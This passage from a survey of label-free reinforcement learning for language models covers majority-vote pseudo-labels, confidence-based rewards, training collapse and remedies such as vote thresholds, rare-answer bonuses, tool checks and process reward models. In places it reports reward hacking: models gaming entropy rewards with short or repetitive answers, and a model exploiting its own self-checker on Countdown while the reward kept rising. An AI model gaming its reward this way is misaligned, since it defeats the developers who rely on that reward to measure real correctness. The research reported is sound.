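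These figures show the largest change a round can produce, and a real update produces only part of it. They also assume that the penalty applies to drift from the latest model. If it applied to drift from the original model, the wrong answer's share would stop rising at 75%. In practice, that penalty is very weak. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives its strength in test-time reinforcement learning as 0.001, which would let the share rise to practically 100%.

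He and colleagues also state a theorem that the majority answer's share converges to 100%, with the remaining share shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, or by half in the example. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its share grows in every round. Growth alone doesn't guarantee convergence to 100%, since the share could keep growing but approach only 80%. The stated speed also requires every round to reach its ideal result.

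The prediction still held in a small test, in which He and colleagues trained a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On each problem, the most common answer started with a share between 7% and 15%, reached 98.5% or more within 50 steps, and never lost the lead. Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts (8 in most of their experiments), and a leading answer with a 15% share will often lose a vote among eight.

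The theorem also assumes that the model learns nothing about one question from the others. Learning across questions is one reason the models that Zuo and colleagues trained could do better than their initial votes.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. On three competition tests, the model trained on votes at first did as well as the other, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell, while its reward kept rising because its solutions increasingly agreed with each other. A developer without correctness labels would have seen only the rising reward.

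Adjusting the temperature, batch size, drift penalty or number of rollouts mostly changed when the decline began. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

The team also compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's certainty about its own tokens. All five made the model more confident, but they failed in different ways.

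| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reaching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

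The failures of the last three follow from their formulas. Because long answers have lower probabilities, a model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but rewards repetition, because once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, the next repetition is almost certain and each of its tokens raises the average.

The dataset-wide results don't show whether the early gains came from correcting wrong answers, so He and colleagues trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Only 3 of the 25 runs changed whether the model's most probable answer was correct, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was as right or wrong as before. The effect of training depended on whether the solution with the highest reward was usually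 correct.

Small datasets seemed safer. Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. With 32 problems, the model drifted about half as far from its starting point as with 512. He and colleagues think the model was memorising a few answers without changing how it solved other problems, and they recommend test-time training as a safe use of these rewards.

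A small dataset doesn't guarantee safety, though. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost none of the votes were right, but agreement between rollouts rose towards 100% and accuracy fell to zero. The model had solved only 0.8% of these problems before training, so there was little correct reasoning to strengthen.

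Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak. This is a fair test, since a developer without labels couldn't identify the peak. Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, majority voting collapsed in 3 and a reward for low token entropy in 11.

The time until collapse may help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes and recorded when fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the test took less than a fifth of the computation. The researchers say the test needs no true answers, but they count a reward as correct if it matches the reward a true answer would give. A developer without labels would need some other sign of collapse.

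### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

A vote can go wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, or because an unlucky set of rollouts hides its preference for the right one. Wang and colleagues separate these causes for questions with two possible answers and a model that isn't changing. Let ρ be the probability that one rollout is right. B is 1 if ρ is below one half, which means that the underlying majority is wrong, and 0 otherwise. V is the probability that a vote among m rollouts disagrees with the underlying majority. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

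U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the underlying majority is right, this reduces to V, so the vote is wrong only when sampling misleads it. If the underlying majority is wrong, it becomes 1 − V, and the vote is right only when sampling happens to mislead it. V shrinks quickly as the number of votes grows:

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The table gives exact values of U for two questions.

| Rollouts in the vote | Vote wrong if each rollout is right 60% of the time | Vote wrong if each rollout is right 40% of the time |
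|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

More rollouts make the first label more likely to be correct and the second more likely to be wrong. Suppose a set of 100 questions has 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Going from 1 rollout to 65 cuts the expected share of wrong labels from 44% to 23%, but no number of rollouts can bring it below 20%.

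With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, and the vote can by chance replace one wrong answer with another. The formula is then no longer exact, but with enough votes the winner is still the model's most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong.

On AMC, Wang and colleagues found that votes among 64 rollouts gave steadier labels and training than votes among 16. They also designed a training method that makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 settings, though every method collapsed in two of those 24. They aimed it only at sampling errors because they concluded that a wrong underlying majority generally can't be identified without outside information.

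### Mostly right rewards from a wrong label

Test-time training can work even when the majority answer is wrong on most problems. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

Suppose the model writes 32 solutions to a problem whose answer is 6. Five solutions answer 8, two answer 6, and the other 25 are scattered across other wrong answers. The pseudo-label is 8 because it is the most common answer. The 25 scattered answers get a reward of 0, just as they would with the true label. Only the five 8s and the two 6s get the wrong reward, so 25 of the 32 rewards, or 78%, are correct. Zuo and colleagues call correct rewards from a wrong label "lucky hits".

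Their figures fit this explanation. The most common answer made up an average of 16.6% of the model's solutions. If that held for problems with a wrong pseudo-label, and the right answer hardly ever came up on them, about 83% of the rewards on those problems would be correct. All the rewards would be correct on the 37% of problems with a correct pseudo-label, which gives an overall figure of

0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.83 ≈ 0.90

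That is close to the measured 92%.

Counting correct rewards makes the training look better than it is, because every positive reward in the example goes to the wrong answer. GRPO also gives each rewarded solution a larger push when few solutions share the reward. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that if a fraction f of the solutions match the pseudo-label, each of them has an advantage of

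√[(1 − f)/f]

At 5 out of 32 this is 2.3, and at 24 out of 32 it is only 0.58, so a wrong answer with a narrow lead can quickly become more common. As it does, the share of correct rewards falls. Once the model answers 8 in 95% of its solutions, at most 5% of the rewards can be correct.

### What wrong majorities can still teach

He and colleagues also trained a model almost entirely on wrong labels. They chose 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 rollouts was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. The training labels came from votes among only eight rollouts, so one or two were right by chance early on, but none were after 100 steps. The model's accuracy on two competition tests still improved.

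The most likely explanation is that the training raised the model's confidence on other problems too. A general increase in confidence helps on problems where the model already favours the right answer. In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right, but the same two had also done so when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually likely to benefit. The result shows that such transfer is possible but not how common it is.

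Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format. Results from Zuo and colleagues are consistent with this. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, training on the majority answer raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may have lost many points by rambling or failing to finish. The model could learn to stop and state an answer even when the training label was wrong.

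Wrong labels can do harm even when the trained model improves on the starting model. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, described earlier, training on a model's own wrong answers gave much lower accuracy than training on correct ones.

### Remedies and the information they add

*MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind still depend on how often the model generates each answer. The remedies below differ in what they use besides that frequency. A "confident wrong majority" here is a wrong answer with a clear lead, such as 60% or 80% of the rollouts.

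| Remedy | Information it adds | Can it overturn a confident wrong majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter vote thresholds | None from outside the model | No |
| Bonus for rare answers | None about which answer is right | No, but it can keep the right answer among the samples |
| Second, altered copy of the model | Which answers survive a change to the model | Sometimes |
| Tool checks | The result of a computation | Yes, if a sampled right answer passes the check |
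| Scoring model trained on labelled solutions | What the scorer learned from those labels | Yes, if the model samples the right answer |

**Stricter thresholds.** Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, they reward no answer as correct. They also penalise answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and above-average token entropy, reasoning that when votes are scattered, wrong answers are easier to recognise than right ones.

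With 32 rollouts per problem, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, from 16.8% with ordinary voting. Its average over five benchmarks rose by 7.7 points, but most of that gain came from Minerva, on which ordinary voting was unstable. The average gain on the other four was 2.8 points.

The penalties mattered more than the thresholds. Removing the thresholds cut a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 3.9%, while removing the penalties instead cut it to 1.2%, lower than before training. With the same model, the method did worse than ordinary voting on Minerva, whose physics-based problems allow the same answer to be rounded or written differently. This split the votes for the right answer, so the method often had no positive label to learn from.

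If a model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%, Sydney passes both thresholds. The method removes weak majorities, which are often wrong, but it cannot reject a strong majority that is wrong.

**Exploration bonuses.** Hwang and Hwang add a bonus for rare answers to the reward. If n of the G rollouts in a group give the same answer, each of them gets an extra −c ln(n/G), where c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the model has almost collapsed, so that G − 1 rollouts give the leading answer and one gives another. The leader earns 1 − c ln((G − 1)/G), and the other answer earns c ln G. The other answer does better when

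c > 1/ln(G − 1)

For groups of eight, this threshold is 0.514. In the experiments, a bonus of 0.6 was enough to prevent collapse, but 0.45 was too weak. A bonus added after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation must be about two to three times as large.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's leading answer was wrong on half. Without the bonus, the model collapsed onto a single answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked, compared with less than 2% with a bonus of 0.6. The bonus also raised the share of problems with at least one right answer among 32 samples from 56.1% to 71.0%. But only 36.5% of samples were right, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training.

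They also prove that a bonus of this kind can't change which answer leads when the model trains on one problem by itself. The bonus treats all answers alike, so it can slow or stop the leading answer's growth but can't favour the right answer. This result may not hold when the model trains on several problems at once, because an update for one problem may reorder the answers to another.

**A second, altered model.** Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, make a temporary copy of the model and train it for one step to lower the probability of the tokens it is most confident about. Both versions then answer the question. If an answer has a share p₀ in the original model's samples and p₁ in the altered copy's, its score is

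2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose the original answers "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" 20%, while the copy answers "Sydney" 10% of the time and "Canberra" 60%. Sydney scores 0.18 and Canberra scores 0.30, so Canberra becomes the pseudo-label. This scoring can overturn a strong majority, but it doesn't measure which city is right. A correct majority would be overturned in the same way if the alteration disrupted it more than it disrupted a wrong alternative.

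The right answer must also appear in both sets of samples. If all of the original's answers are "Sydney", Canberra has a p₀ of 0 and scores 0, however often the copy gives it. Even when Canberra has the highest score, the original majority answer still gets a reward of 0.5.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, the method raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy to 31.4%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary voting and 31.5% for training on true answers. Qwen3-8B gained much less over voting (50.9% against 50.2%), and training on true answers gave 53.5%. Du and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the method improves on voting, but its advantage varies a lot between models.

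**Tool checks.** In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a second language model turn each solution into a short Python program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes (five instead of one in their best setting).

Suppose 40 rollouts answer 8 and 10 give the correct answer, 6, and each solution that passes the check gets four extra votes. If nine of the correct solutions pass and none of the wrong ones do, the correct answer wins by 46 votes to 40. If four of the wrong solutions also pass, the wrong answer wins by 56 to 46. The method therefore depends heavily on the check's accuracy, and a small verifier judged only about 73% of the solutions correctly. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding those that failed.

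The method beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons across models and benchmarks. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The checks changed the pseudo-label on 5% to 13% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Some of those changes may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but the higher accuracy suggests they helped overall.

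The difference was greater on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, where a dedicated solver can check the answer. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training on votes, and 78.5% after training with the checks. Liao and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a reliable tool for checking answers. Calculation can't establish facts such as which city is Australia's capital. Even when a tool is available, a program that repeats a solution's misreading of the question will confirm the wrong answer.

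A model can sometimes act as its own checker when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own expressions, and its verdicts served as the rewards. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit the checker. They then recovered, and accuracy rose well above what an entropy reward achieved. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

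**A scorer trained on labelled solutions.** The last remedy uses correctness labels from other problems. Hwang and Hwang used a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, to choose the best of 32 samples. This model can rank a right answer with one vote above a wrong answer with 31, because it scores the reasoning rather than counting votes. Like any learned reward model, it depends on its training carrying over to the new problems.

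The scorer chose a right answer on 52.6% of problems after ordinary vote training, 56.9% after training with the bonus for rare answers, and 60.3% when choosing from the untrained model's samples. Training on votes had improved the average sample but left fewer problems with any right answer for the scorer to find. A developer who plans to use a scorer may therefore get better results by applying it before any training on votes.

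None of these remedies can select an answer that the model never samples. If the model answers "Sydney" in every rollout, majority voting gives each rollout a reward of 1, while a correctness label would give each a reward of 0. In both cases GRPO subtracts the average reward, which leaves every rollout with zero and gives no training signal. To correct the error, someone has to add "Canberra" to the training data.
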